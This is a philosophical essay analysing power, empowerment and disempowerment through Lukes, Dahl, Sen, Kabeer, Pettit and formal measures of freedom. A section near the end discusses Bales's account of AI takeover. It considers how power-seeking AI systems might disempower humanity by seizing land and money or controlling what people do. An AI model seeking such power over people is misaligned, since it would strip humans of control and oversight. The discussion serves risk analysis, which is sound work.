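People mostly want power for what it brings, and some abilities bring nothing worth having. Suppose a prison lets its inmates choose among four hundred shades of gray for their cell walls. They can now bring about hundreds of things that they couldn't before, but it would be absurd to say that the prison had empowered them. The claim would be reasonable if the prison let them choose their own work or see their families. The obvious explanation is that work and family are good for people, or that people want them, while shades of gray don't matter.

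Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, singles out the capacity to construct a flourishing life among the forms of power-to. But for AI systems he uses Joseph Carlsmith's definition, on which power is roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money and control of a useful technology count as power, but a choice between shades of gray doesn't, because it helps hardly anyone do anything else. With this definition, one can explain why some options add little to a person's power without saying which lives are good.

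How much a power matters to someone doesn't depend only on how many purposes it serves. A widower may care more about the right to be buried beside his wife, which serves only one purpose, than about a large raise. This shows that what he wants affects how much a power matters to him, but not that his wants or his welfare determine whether he has it.

### Lukes and the shaping of wants

In the first edition of *Power* (1974; second edition 2005), the political theorist Steven Lukes defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests. He included interests because people affect each other constantly, and a useful concept of power has to pick out the significant effects.

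Lukes was arguing against two earlier views. Dahl had studied political decisions in New Haven to see who won when people's preferences conflicted. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that power also keeps issues off the agenda, but they still looked for people with grievances. If there were none, they presumed that everyone agreed. Lukes thought both views left out the "supreme and most insidious exercise of power", which is to stop people from having grievances by shaping what they believe and want. If A gets B to want whatever suits A, there will be no conflict to observe. A definition that mentions B's interests can still count this as power, because those interests may differ from the wants A gave him.

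To show that A has this kind of power, one needs evidence of what B would have thought or done otherwise, and of how A prevented it. Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. They were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay to Gary's strong party organization and its domination by one company, U.S. Steel. East Chicago had several steel companies. The comparison gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a dominant company, but it is weaker evidence that anybody changed what people in Gary wanted. Lukes himself places the study on the borderline between Bachrach and Baratz's view and his own.

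Lukes defines B's "real interests" as what B would choose under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power, rather than as a list of goods. This protects B from a tyrant who claims to know what is good for him, but it makes the definition of power circular. To know whether A has power over B, we need to know B's interests, and to know B's interests, we need to know what B would choose if A had no power over him. We could avoid the circle by asking what B would choose without any of A's influence, but then B would also lose whatever A had truthfully taught him.

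The definition also gives odd results when the influence stays the same but the outcome changes. In the original case, the nurse acts in the patient's interests, so she has at most what Lukes calls "short-term power", which ends once the patient recognizes his real interests. If the pharmacy has mixed up the bottles, she affects him contrary to his interests, so she exercises power over him in the full sense. Yet the pharmacy's mistake did not change her ability to get him to do things.

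### What Lukes withdrew

In 2005 Lukes reprinted his original text almost unaltered, with a new introduction in which he called the definition a mistake. One reason was that it confused power with the exercise of power. Another was that "you can be powerful by satisfying and advancing others' interests". He now considered domination, his term for power that works against people's interests, to be only one kind of power. He also thought he had been wrong to discuss only pairs of actors who each had a single set of interests, because everyone has many interests and they conflict.

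Bales borrows an example from Amy Allen that supports the second reason. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays which position. The players consent, and it improves their skills, careers and well-being. The coach plainly has power over them, but under the 1974 definition this would be authority or influence without power, because the coach's interests don't conflict with the players'.

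Lukes kept the idea that power can shape people's wants, and he still describes domination partly in terms of interests. Using "domination" for power that works against people seems sensible, because "power" can then cover both the coach and the tyrant.

### Power and luck

A desire-based analysis avoids having to say what is good for people. The crudest version equates having power with getting what you want, which wrongly implies that a farmer who wants rain and gets it has power over the weather. Alvin Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) improves on this by analyzing power as getting what one wants *if* one wants it. On this analysis, the farmer has power over the weather only if he would also get a dry week if he wanted one. The analysis also plausibly handles the woman who never touched her savings. She didn't want a house, but she had the power to get one for fifty years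 because she would have got one if she had wanted it.

Brian Barry made a related distinction in the article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", which *Power and Luck* discusses. Luck, in his sense, is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much trying increases your probability of getting it. Suppose you and two other people decide something by majority vote, and toss a coin if there's a tie.

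| The other two voters | Your chance if you don't vote (luck) | Your chance if you vote | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want what you want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both want the opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

You do equally well in the first two rows, but your vote makes a difference only in the second. For Barry, you are more powerful if you can overcome a wider range of opposing preferences among other people. So if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

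Keith Dowding developed Barry's idea into a definition. He noticed that luck and decisiveness change whenever other people change their minds, while a person's power should not. He therefore defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, in all possible worlds that are like the actual one except for the preferences of everyone else. If each of the other two voters is equally likely to agree or disagree with you, you get

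$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0=\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

However, somebody who has no vote and simply waits for the result gets

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0=\tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is a lot of power for someone with none. Averaging over other people's preferences doesn't remove luck from the result. To remove it, one has to subtract what would have happened anyway, as Barry's notion of decisiveness does, and this leaves the voter with 1/4 and the bystander with 0.

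Dowding also thinks luck can be systematic. Capitalists in a competitive democracy often get what they want without acting, because politicians who need votes soon won't risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy. In his view this makes capitalists lucky, and they are powerful only if they could respond when someone challenged their interests. In *Power and Luck*, which argues against the hope of a purely analytical concept of power, Lukes and LaDawn Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians just by doing business, even without trying to, since a government's chances of re-election depend on how capitalists invest and hire.

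This is a good objection to defining luck as success without trying. It would be better to ask, as Goldman does, whether policy would change to match if capitalists wanted something else. If it would, they aren't just lucky that policy suits them, even if they never lobby anyone. If it wouldn't, they are more like the lucky farmer in a rainy year.

### Becoming free by wanting less

Isaiah Berlin's objection to defining freedom as satisfied desire also applies to power. Suppose a prisoner wants a second blanket, a visit from his children and his release, and the guards bring him only the blanket. If he stops wanting the other two, he has no unsatisfied desires, so on this definition he is completely free, although the door is still locked. According to Gram and colleagues, Berlin called this the doctrine of sour grapes, after Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were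 sour anyway. The negative freedom that Berlin described in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) depends, roughly, on which options are open to you.

Goldman's "if" seems to protect his analysis from this objection. The prisoner no longer wants to go home, but if he did, he still wouldn't get there. Adaptive preferences, which are desires people have adjusted to fit what they can get, can still create a problem in another way. Suppose the prisoner has trained himself to want to go home only if he hears the guard unlocking the door to release him. It's then true that if he wanted to go home, he would get there, even though he can do nothing to get out.

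To avoid this result, we have to ask what would happen if he wanted to leave while the door was still locked. But then his desire only identifies an outcome, and the standard is now whether he could bring that outcome about. This more or less turns the desire-based analysis into a capacity-based one.

Adaptive preferences matter in practice because people with little power often accept their situation. Amartya Sen, whom Kabeer quotes in *Three faces of agency in feminist economics* (2020), says that inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived". Gram and colleagues cite an ethnography of a South Indian fishing village where women often saw domestic violence as a force of nature that emerged when men lost their tempers. If power were satisfied desire, a woman who had stopped hoping for a peaceful marriage would have more power than a neighbor in the same situation who still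 wanted one. A teacher who persuaded her that she could expect better would be disempowering her, at least until her marriage became peaceful.

Not every contented person has adapted to a lack of power. *Empowerment, Citizenship and Gender Justice* (Kabeer, 2012) discusses Usha Menon's study of upper-caste Hindu women in Orissa, who stay within the family compound and regard their seclusion as a sign of superiority. Kabeer criticizes the study for not allowing that some of these women might feel oppressed. But one can tell how much power they have without judging whether their preference is authentic. A woman who doesn't care to go out still has the power to do so, unless her family would stop her.

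### Sen on fasting and starving

A person can also get what she really wants and still have no say in it. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen imagines a woman, Natasha, who would choose to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians order her to stay at home, they obviously violate her freedom. But Sen thinks they also violate it if they order her to go out, even though she would have gone anyway.

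The same thought lies behind Sen's comparison of a person who fasts with a person who starves. They may eat equally little and be equally weak, but the person fasting could eat. *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, in the magazine Frontline, applies the comparison to poets in garrets, who are in poor health whether they choose to starve or society forces them to. We therefore cannot tell what people are able to do just from how well nourished they are.

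Fasting also illustrates a second distinction of Sen's, between well-being and agency. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, he describes them as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other. Agency concerns the goals a person has reason to pursue, which needn't include her own good. Suppose a woman goes on hunger strike for the right to vote, and her jailers force-feed her. They probably improve her well-being, but they take away almost the only thing she could still do for her cause.

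A desire theorist might reply that she wants the vote more than she wants food, so being able to strike is good for her after all. But even if the strike fails and ruins her health, the choice to continue it or call it off was still hers. Ananta Kumar Giri considers Sen's division between agency and well-being unhelpful, and thinks that Sen neglects how people develop themselves. That may be a fair complaint about Sen's picture of a good life, but it's hard to describe what the jailers did without separating agency from well-being in some way.

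### Kabeer's three dimensions

Naila Kabeer, who works on gender and development, builds on Sen's ideas in *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (1999). She defines women's empowerment as a process in which women gain the ability to make strategic life choices after having been denied it. This ability has three dimensions. Resources can be material, human or social, and include future claims as well as present access. Agency is the process of making choices and carrying them out, and achievements are the outcomes.

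*Gender equality and women's empowerment* (Kabeer, 2005) adds several conditions. The choices must be strategic ones, such as where to live, whether and whom to marry, and how many children to have, which helps with borderline cases. Alternatives must exist, and people must be able to see that they exist. People must also have been disempowered before, so a billionaire who makes another billion gains power without becoming empowered in Kabeer's sense.

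Whether this brings welfare back in depends on what achievements are doing in the analysis. The International Food Policy Research Institute publishes a widely used index of women's empowerment in agriculture, and its *WEAI Glossary* (2025) quotes a version of Kabeer's scheme that explains achievements as "well-being outcomes". If these outcomes are part of empowerment, then of two women who gain the same freedom to choose a husband, the one who marries happily is more empowered. That can't be right, unless the unhappy marriage also takes away some of her choices. (The same passage includes deception and manipulation among the forms that agency can take, so a woman might exercise her new power by manipulating her husband.)

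Kabeer's 2005 article suggests a better reading. In it, resources and agency together make up people's potential for living the lives they want, and achievements are the extent to which they realize it. Researchers can't observe this potential directly, so they have to look at what people do with it. In Kabeer's example, a woman's new paid job is much better evidence of empowerment if she took it to become more self-reliant than if it was a "distress sale" of her labor. If the achievement counted in itself, her reason for taking the job wouldn't matter. According to BroadAgenda's report on a talk, Kabeer said outright that we need to distinguish empowerment from welfare and well-being, which are good things but "not necessarily about challenging power".

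That last phrase brings in a different value. Kabeer distinguishes agency that makes women more effective in their given roles from agency that challenges those roles. In India, for example, child mortality fell as more women learned to read, which can mean that women became more effective as mothers. Kabeer finds a smaller gap between the death rates of girls and boys more significant, because it goes against the belief that daughters are worth less than sons. By 2012 Kabeer was explicit that choices which devalue the chooser or undermine other people's ability to choose don't fit most feminist understandings of empowerment, even when they involve active agency.

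So Kabeer's analysis requires a view about equality, though not one about welfare. A woman might gain authority in her household and use it to keep her daughter-in-law indoors. Kabeer has good reasons not to celebrate this, and an aid agency shouldn't count it as a success. But the older woman can now decide things that others used to decide for her, and her daughter-in-law would readily agree that she has power.

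### Empowered and worse off, looked after and powerless

Suppose a new law lets a woman leave her husband's house, and a cousin offers her a job in the city. Her husband used to decide where she lived, and now she does. He has lost some power, and it would be strange if she hadn't gained any. If she goes and ends up poorer and lonelier than she would have been at home, a sensible welfare-based analysis can still say that the law and the job empowered her, because they made good outcomes possible. But if, unknown to anyone, every life open to her in the city would have turned out worse than staying, that analysis implies that she gained no power.

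In the opposite case, a rich man gives his wife whatever she asks for because he enjoys pleasing her. She has no money of her own, and no court would make him support her. Her life goes well and her desires are satisfied. She also passes Goldman's test, since her husband would pay if she wanted to study medicine. Dowding's idea of varying other people's preferences shows what she lacks. If her husband grew tired of being generous, she would get very little, so she is mostly lucky rather than powerful. Kabeer similarly expects a woman's capacity for strategic choice to be limited if she gets her resources mainly as a dependent. But if the wife could change her husband's mind whenever he turned stingy, she would have some power. The stingier he could get before she failed, the more power she would have.

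Gram and colleagues describe a less extreme marriage. A young Nepalese wife wants a child, but she also wants to finish university and get a job, and she worries about having enough time for both. Her husband proposes that she give up her studies and stay at home. Gram and colleagues think this could be called disempowering, because he would control her access to material well-being, or empowering, because she would no longer have to juggle study and child care. They think choosing between these descriptions requires relying on values. But being spared a burden is mainly a benefit. It adds to her power only if she can use the time for something else, and she would have to weigh that gain against losing a degree that would let her earn her own living. If she accepts, she may be happier, but she will probably have less power.

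## Power defined as a capacity, used or not

On a capacity-based analysis, a person's power depends only on what she could do, whether or not she would want to do it or benefit from it. The young Nepalese wife would therefore lose power by leaving university even if she would have stayed at home after graduating, because the degree would have let her do something else.

### Dahl's street corner

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he insisted that he had power over them. A policeman does have power over drivers when he orders them to turn and they would otherwise have gone straight on. This is why Dahl's definition of power mentions what B "would not otherwise do".

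Dahl also proposed a way to measure power. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that his student Jones will read a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request makes no difference. Dahl then threatens to fail him, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. The amount of Dahl's power over Jones, with respect to this book and by means of this threat, is the difference:

$$M = P(\text{reads}\mid\text{threat}) - P(\text{reads}\mid\text{no threat}) = 0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98.$$

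*M* is zero for the polite request. It is also zero for the man on the street corner, since the drivers keep right whatever he says. It can also be negative. If asking your son to stay home and mow the lawn always sends him off swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed, *M* is −1. The definition of *M* doesn't include anyone's interests, so *M* is the same whether or not the book does Jones any good.

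Dahl's measure is about capacity in one respect, since a professor who would never threaten a student can still have a score of 0.98 if a threat would make that much difference. But Dahl reads the probabilities as how likely one thing is *when* another happens, which can differ from what would happen if someone acted. In another of his examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. If the president makes these appeals only when the votes already look promising, the figures could be the same even if no appeal ever changed a senator's mind. To know how much power he has, we need to know what the Senate would do if he appealed for a bill that he would normally have kept quiet about. Dahl saw that his definition raised questions about causation and deliberately avoided them.

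### Confusing power with its exercise

Aristotle reports that the Megarians, a rival school, thought people can do something only while they are doing it. He objected that a builder would then lose his skill whenever he put down his tools. Hume later denied that there is any real difference between a power and its exercise. Anthony Kenny argued in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975) that equating the two is a fallacy, which philosophers call the exercise fallacy. Peter Morriss accused political scientists of the same fallacy in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987).

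The exercise fallacy is equating power with its use. Researchers commit it if they treat a list of who won which disputes as a list of who has power. They will miss a governor whose veto is so certain that the legislature never sends him a bill he dislikes. Dahl's definition avoids the fallacy because it is about what A *can* get B to do, but he also writes that power seems to involve "a successful attempt", which would mean that power has to be used. Lukes later acknowledged that his 1974 definition committed the fallacy.

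People who ask about power often want to know about power that hasn't been used. As Lukes explains, Morriss thinks we talk about power in practical, moral and evaluative contexts. In a practical context, an intelligence agency choosing which officials to bribe wants to know what they could do for it, and what they have done so far is only evidence of that. In moral contexts, a lack of power can be an excuse. If two people stand on a riverbank while a child drowns, the one who can't swim has an excuse that the strong swimmer lacks, although both of them did nothing. Someone evaluating a society may ask how much its citizens can do, or how far they are at one another's mercy.

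The sociologist Bruno Latour suggested abandoning the notion of power because it doesn't explain anything. Lukes compares this kind of complaint to Molière's joke about the doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because of its "dormitive power". But it is useful for an estate agent to know beforehand that someone has the power to buy a house, even though that power is a poor explanation of why she bought one.

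Kenny and Morriss also warn against identifying a power with whatever it depends on, which Kenny calls its vehicle. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself that power. Similarly, the woman's savings are not her power to buy a house. If house prices rise tenfold, she may lose the power even though her savings stay the same. Dowding, in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), replies that this "vehicle fallacy" is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally, so that the power of money depends on how it is distributed. Her savings would then count for less if everyone else became richer. This seems a reasonable way to measure her power, but it works because it accounts for what the money can do.

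### Having an ability and being in a position to use it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) says that a trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. She would have the specific ability if she were standing at the service line with a ball and racquet.

Morriss draws a similar distinction between ability and what he calls ableness. Poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since they can chew and swallow it as well as rich people can, but they lack the ableness because they can't afford any. Morriss thinks ableness is usually what matters when we ask how much power people have in a society. This is surely right, since a prisoner locked in a cell has lost power even though he still has the ability to walk home.

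You can empower people by changing them or by changing their circumstances. To be able to swim, for example, people need both the skill and somewhere to swim. A program that offers only lessons or only a pool may add nothing to what people are able to do if the other is missing.

Abilities also differ in the range of conditions in which a person can exercise them. The encyclopedia describes a player who can serve only on a well-kept court with little wind and no distractions. Simon Kittle calls such an ability local, and calls an ability global if a person can exercise it in a wide range of conditions. The rich man's wife, who gets whatever she asks for while her husband is feeling generous, has a very local power to study medicine. Her own bank account would make that power more global, even if he never stopped being generous.

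### What a person would do if they tried

The simplest account of "could" is the conditional analysis, which says that a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. It resembles Goldman's analysis of power, with trying in place of wanting. It is right in most cases. For example, it implies that you can raise your arm but can't lift a car.

One objection to the analysis is that it demands too much. Suppose a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it isn't true that she would have made the putt if she had tried. But she is able to make putts like that. A defender can reply that the analysis is about specific ability, which she lacked this time, and that she still has the general ability. Romy Jaster proposes instead that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend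 to. This suits power well, since even a powerful senator sometimes loses a vote.

Keith Lehrer gave the standard counterexample in the other direction. Someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional is true, yet he lacks the ability. According to the encyclopedia, the example depends only on the fact that psychological obstacles can take away abilities just as external ones can, not on any controversial claim about free will.

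Philosophers have tried several repairs. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's man can't have the desire. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues require that some "practically available" action would lead to the result if the person tried it. The encyclopedia's objection is that they don't explain why taking a candy is practically available to most people and not to Lehrer's man. Michael Fara and others compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility, which an object can have even when something prevents the disposition from showing. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if you struck it. But Randolph Clarke thinks that if something would stop you from acting, and it isn't up to you whether it is there, you may well be, in an ordinary sense, unable to act.

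A definition of power could require that the person also be able to try. This is circular as an analysis of ability, since being able to try is itself an ability. But it doesn't bring in welfare, and it allows for a distinction that matters in practice. Suppose that the woman with the savings grew up in poverty, and panics so badly at the thought of a large withdrawal that she can never make one. Her life might look just like that of a woman who has no use for the money, and be just as happy, but only the other woman has the power to buy a house. A therapist who cured the first woman's panic would empower her without adding to her savings.

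It is often hard to distinguish "can't bring herself to" from "would rather not." But the distinction is psychological, and someone could make it without deciding whether she ought to buy a house.

### Options a person doesn't know about

Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, describes a prisoner whose cell has a combination lock. Nothing stops him from entering the right combination, 7-3-5-1-9-2-8, but he doesn't know it. Ian Carter, whose account of freedom Garnett criticizes, holds that redescribing an action doesn't create another liberty. Since entering those digits is the same action as opening the lock, Carter seems committed to saying either that the prisoner is free to open it, so that his captors have failed to imprison him, or that he isn't free to press the buttons.

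Garnett prefers an account on which people are at liberty to do whatever they would do if they tried. The prisoner can enter those digits if he tries, but if he tries to open the lock he will almost certainly fail. His ignorance therefore limits his liberty, whoever is responsible for it. Defenders of negative freedom may reply that Garnett has described ability or power, not liberty. That objection doesn't count against using the account for power.

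*Ability and knowledge*, by Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes a causal from an epistemic sense of ability. You can know that you are able to guarantee a result without knowing how. The prisoner is in this position if he knows that some sequence of buttons would let him out. If the lock allows any number of attempts and each takes five seconds, he can try all ten million seven-digit combinations in 579 days if he never sleeps. So he has the power to get out within a few years, but hardly any power to get out tonight.

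Not knowing that an option exists raises a further problem. Suppose an aunt secretly leaves a woman a fortune in an account that the bank will never mention to her. If the woman tried to buy a house, she would apply for a loan, the bank would refuse, and she would give up. The conditional analysis correctly implies that the fortune hasn't given her the power to buy one. But suppose a new law allows wives to leave their husbands, and one wife hasn't heard of it. If she walked out, the police who would once have brought her back would leave her alone. She would succeed if she tried, so the same analysis implies that she already has the power to leave.

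This is correct but incomplete. Her husband, who has read about the law, now has a reason to keep newspapers out of the house, because only her ignorance keeps her there. But the friend who finally tells her about the law seems to have empowered her. The law made her causally able to leave, and the friend enabled her to consider that option when deciding what to do. Kabeer similarly requires that people be able to see their alternatives.

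A person whose requests backfire can gain power by learning that they do. If a father's requests always make his son do the opposite, the father can get him out of the house whenever he likes by asking him to stay and mow the lawn, but only once the father has noticed the pattern.

### The kindly master

Unused power over other people is more controversial than unused savings, since it seems to affect those people even while nobody uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997) and later work, the political philosopher Philip Pettit discusses a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because his master could interfere at will and with impunity, so the slave does everything by his master's permission. Pettit calls this condition domination. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be as free as anyone else.

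Pettit builds on Berlin's point that a prisoner can't free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit adds that a slave can't free himself by flattering his master. If the slave becomes so charming that the master loses all desire to interfere, the slave's life will be more comfortable, but he will still depend on the master's goodwill. Berlin thought that freedom requires your options to be open, including the ones you don't want, and Pettit thinks it also requires that no one be able to close them.

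Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that interference that is probable, or that would follow from certain acts, explains most of what is wrong with the slave's situation. Kindly masters have bad moods, run into debt and die, and their heirs may not be kind. The slave may also be free to insult his master and free to go to market, but not free to go to market after insulting him. Carter and Kramer count the combinations of actions open to a person, and the slave has lost every combination that includes something his master wouldn't tolerate. On their account, a slave who has to keep flattering his master to be left alone also isn't free to do as he likes *without* flattering him.

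Kramer also describes a giant who could easily subjugate a nearby village but finds the idea repellent and prefers to live alone in the hills. There is practically no chance that he will interfere with the villagers, whatever they do. Kramer concludes that the giant's strength doesn't make them less free. Pettit's theory seems to imply that it does, because they are safe only as long as he doesn't change his mind.

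Niko Kolodny raises a different problem for Pettit. If people dominate you whenever they are able to interfere with you, it is hard to see how anyone could escape domination. Any ten strangers in the street could join forces against you. A police force strong enough to stop them could also attack you, and so could the citizens who control the police, if enough of them agreed. Protection makes interference less likely, but it always leaves somebody able to interfere. Kolodny thinks the slave's real complaint is that he is another person's inferior in a standing hierarchy. Two neighbors who could each burn down the other's house are exposed to each other's power, but neither is the other's inferior.

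Suppose it is certain that the master will never interfere, whatever the slave does. Pettit's view still implies that the slave is dominated. On Carter and Kramer's view, the master's power does not reduce the slave's freedom, although other people may still restrict it. Kolodny can say that the slave, however safe he is, has a complaint as long as he remains the master's subordinate.

These disagreements are about freedom and about what the slave can complain of. All of them are compatible with the master having power over him. The certainty that someone won't do something doesn't show that he can't. If it did, the woman with the savings would have had no power either, since she was certain never to spend them.

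The master's power does depend, however, on why he is certain never to interfere. If he can't bring himself to raise a whip, as Lehrer's man can't bring himself to touch the candy, then he lacks the power to whip the slave, though he may still have the power to sell him. If the law would stop him, he has lost some power over the slave. But if he just has no wish to interfere and never will, he has as much power as a cruel master.

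Pettit's 1997 definition of domination referred to welfare. It counted a master's power over a slave as domination only if the power was arbitrary, meaning that nothing forced the master to track the slave's interests and opinions. Pettit later put more weight on whether the people subject to a power control it. These conditions help determine whether the master's power is domination, but not whether he has that power.

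### Disempowerment by AI, and power-over that does not disempower

Bales runs into the same issue when he asks whether AI systems that gained a great deal of power would disempower humanity. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

| Form of disempowerment | What people suffer or lose | What the definition mentions besides power |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over them | Legitimacy, which plausibly depends partly on their interests |
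| Incapacitation | The capacity to construct a flourishing life | A flourishing life |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the decisions that shape civilization | Nothing about welfare |

Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that one factor is whether its holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. His definition of incapacitation depends on welfare more directly, because it focuses on the capacity for a flourishing life. That focus is sensible for assessing a danger, but it means people could lose a great many options without being incapacitated in his sense, as long as the remaining options were enough to live well.

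Bales defines disenfranchisement as the loss of humanity's influence as a species, without mentioning what is good for anyone. Oddly, Bales counts the whims of a single human dictator as a form of human influence, so billions of people could have no say in anything and humanity would still not be completely disenfranchised.

The legitimacy condition exists because of cases like Amy Allen's basketball coach. Bales thinks it would be wrong to describe the coach as disempowering the team. He attributes two views to Allen. On the first, power over people is domination unless the holder exercises it *for* their benefit, and on the second, it isn't domination if it in fact benefits them. The views differ over an AI system that hires people at good wages purely for its own ends, because the workers benefit but that isn't why the system employs them. Bales favors the first view, on which this would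 be domination.

A capacity-based analysis can explain the coach's case without either view. The players can't train as they please if they want to stay on the team, but they can leave, and the training lets them do things on the court that they couldn't do before. A second coach might give the same orders and get the same results, but keep the players' passports and wages in a safe. Even if none of them ever wants to leave, and they enjoy their careers just as much, so that their welfare is the same in both cases, the second coach has disempowered them because they have lost the capacity to leave.

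Bales also shows why one can't infer human disempowerment directly from AI empowerment. Domination always disempowers whoever is dominated, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who gets rich by finding a cure for cancer can do more, and so can the patients. The argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to. To conclude that people will lose power, one has to add a claim about how the systems would get or use their power. For instance, they might take land and money that people need, or use their new abilities to control what people do.

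### Empowerment as an increase in capacity

On this analysis, empowering people means increasing what they could bring about on purpose, in their actual circumstances, if they chose to. They must be able to make the choice and know enough to act on it. The definition doesn't require them to benefit from their new power, want it or ever use it.

By this definition, the woman who can now leave her husband for the city has gained power, regardless of how her life there would turn out. The prisoner who stops wanting to go home has gained none, because he still can't go. The definition also covers power over others, since getting somebody to do something is one of the things a person can bring about, and so the nurse had some power over her patient before she spoke to him.

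The word "increase" is harder to apply. If a woman can do everything she could do before and something more, she has clearly gained power. But often people gain some options and lose others, as when a promotion brings more authority and less free time. Dahl already saw this difficulty when he compared his own power with that of the New Haven police. He could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable.

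Counting options doesn't obviously help, because any set of options can look as numerous as any other if you list its members in more detail. Onora O'Neill makes this objection to measuring liberty. Garnett answers that we should count only the most specific things a person could succeed in doing. This list is finite because nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last particle. A more skillful person can control her movements more precisely and therefore has a longer list, which seems right.

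Garnett's method could make the number of options finite, but he leaves open how much each should count. If every option counts equally, the prison that offers its inmates four hundred shades of gray empowers them quite a lot. In the spirit of Carlsmith's definition, giving more weight to options that serve many purposes avoids this result without mentioning welfare. Weighting options by how much they matter to the prisoners would bring desires back into the measure.

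The savings are an easier case. With the money in the bank, the woman could do nearly everything she could have done without it, and could also buy a house. She knew about the money and could have brought herself to spend it, so it empowered her at thirty. She kept that power for as long as the money was enough to buy a house. If she had spent it all on her last day, she would have been using a power she already had. If the bank had failed when she was fifty and she had never found out, she would have lost the power thirty years before she died, even though her life would have gone exactly as it did.

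## Measures of empowerment that mention no welfare

Measuring people's power numerically would help assess cases where someone gains some options and loses others. Several researchers have proposed formulas, and one example is enough to compare them.

Nora stands in a lobby with four unlocked doors, which lead to a library, a garden, a kitchen and the street. She knows where each door leads and has to leave by one of them. She always goes to the garden.

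### Counting options

The simplest measure of what Nora can do is the number of options she has, written #*A*, where *A* is her set of options. Here #*A* is 4, and it would be 2 if someone locked two of the doors.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to rank sets of options in this way. Let $A \succsim B$ mean that *A* offers at least as much freedom of choice as *B*, with $\sim$ for "equally much" and $\succ$ for "more". The axioms, as Ryan (2012) states them in *Freedom of Opportunity*, are:

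1. All sets with a single option offer equal freedom: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone: $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare: if *z* is in neither set, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A\cup\{z\} \succsim B\cup\{z\}$.

If the ranking is also transitive and ranks every set as equal to itself, it follows that

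$$A \succsim B \iff \#A \ge \#B.$$

The reasoning starts with two people who have one door each, one to the library and the other to the garden. They are equally free by axiom 1, and by axiom 3 they remain so if each also gets a door to the kitchen. Repeating this kind of step shows that all pairs of doors give equal freedom, then all sets of three, and so on. Axioms 2 and 3 together imply that a larger set always gives more freedom than a smaller one. Neither the axioms nor the argument refers to what Nora wants or what would be good for her.

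Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", and their theorem is at least as useful for finding which axiom to reject as for justifying counting. Suppose a room has one door to the garden and one to the library, and a builder replaces the library door with a second garden door. By axiom 1, one garden door offers as much freedom as one library door. By axiom 3, adding the other garden door to each set keeps them equal, so two garden doors offer as much freedom as a garden door and a library door. But someone with two garden doors ends up in the garden whichever one she uses. Axiom 3 doesn't allow for the fact that how much an option adds depends on what a person already has.

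Economists have tried to repair this. Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, according to Ryan, to sort options into as few groups of similar ones as possible and count the groups. The garden doors then count as one option. But somebody has to decide what is similar. In the prison that lets its inmates choose among four hundred shades of gray, there are forty groups if shades at most nine steps apart are similar, and one if all grays are. Klemisch-Ahlert's 1993 approach considers the range of a person's options, and one of its axioms is that an option adds nothing if it lies between others the person already has. This is plausible for gray paint, since the lightest and darkest shades would do about as well as all four hundred. It is less plausible for a shower that runs either freezing or scalding, since a warm setting would add something.

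A count of options also includes those that nobody could want. If the fourth door led into a burning room instead of the street, Nora would still have four options. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that if freedom of choice is valuable in itself, adding an option that any rational person must rank below those already available doesn't make that freedom more valuable. But this condition conflicts with four others that look equally reasonable. Two of them are that a single option offers no valuable freedom and that adding an option never makes freedom less valuable.

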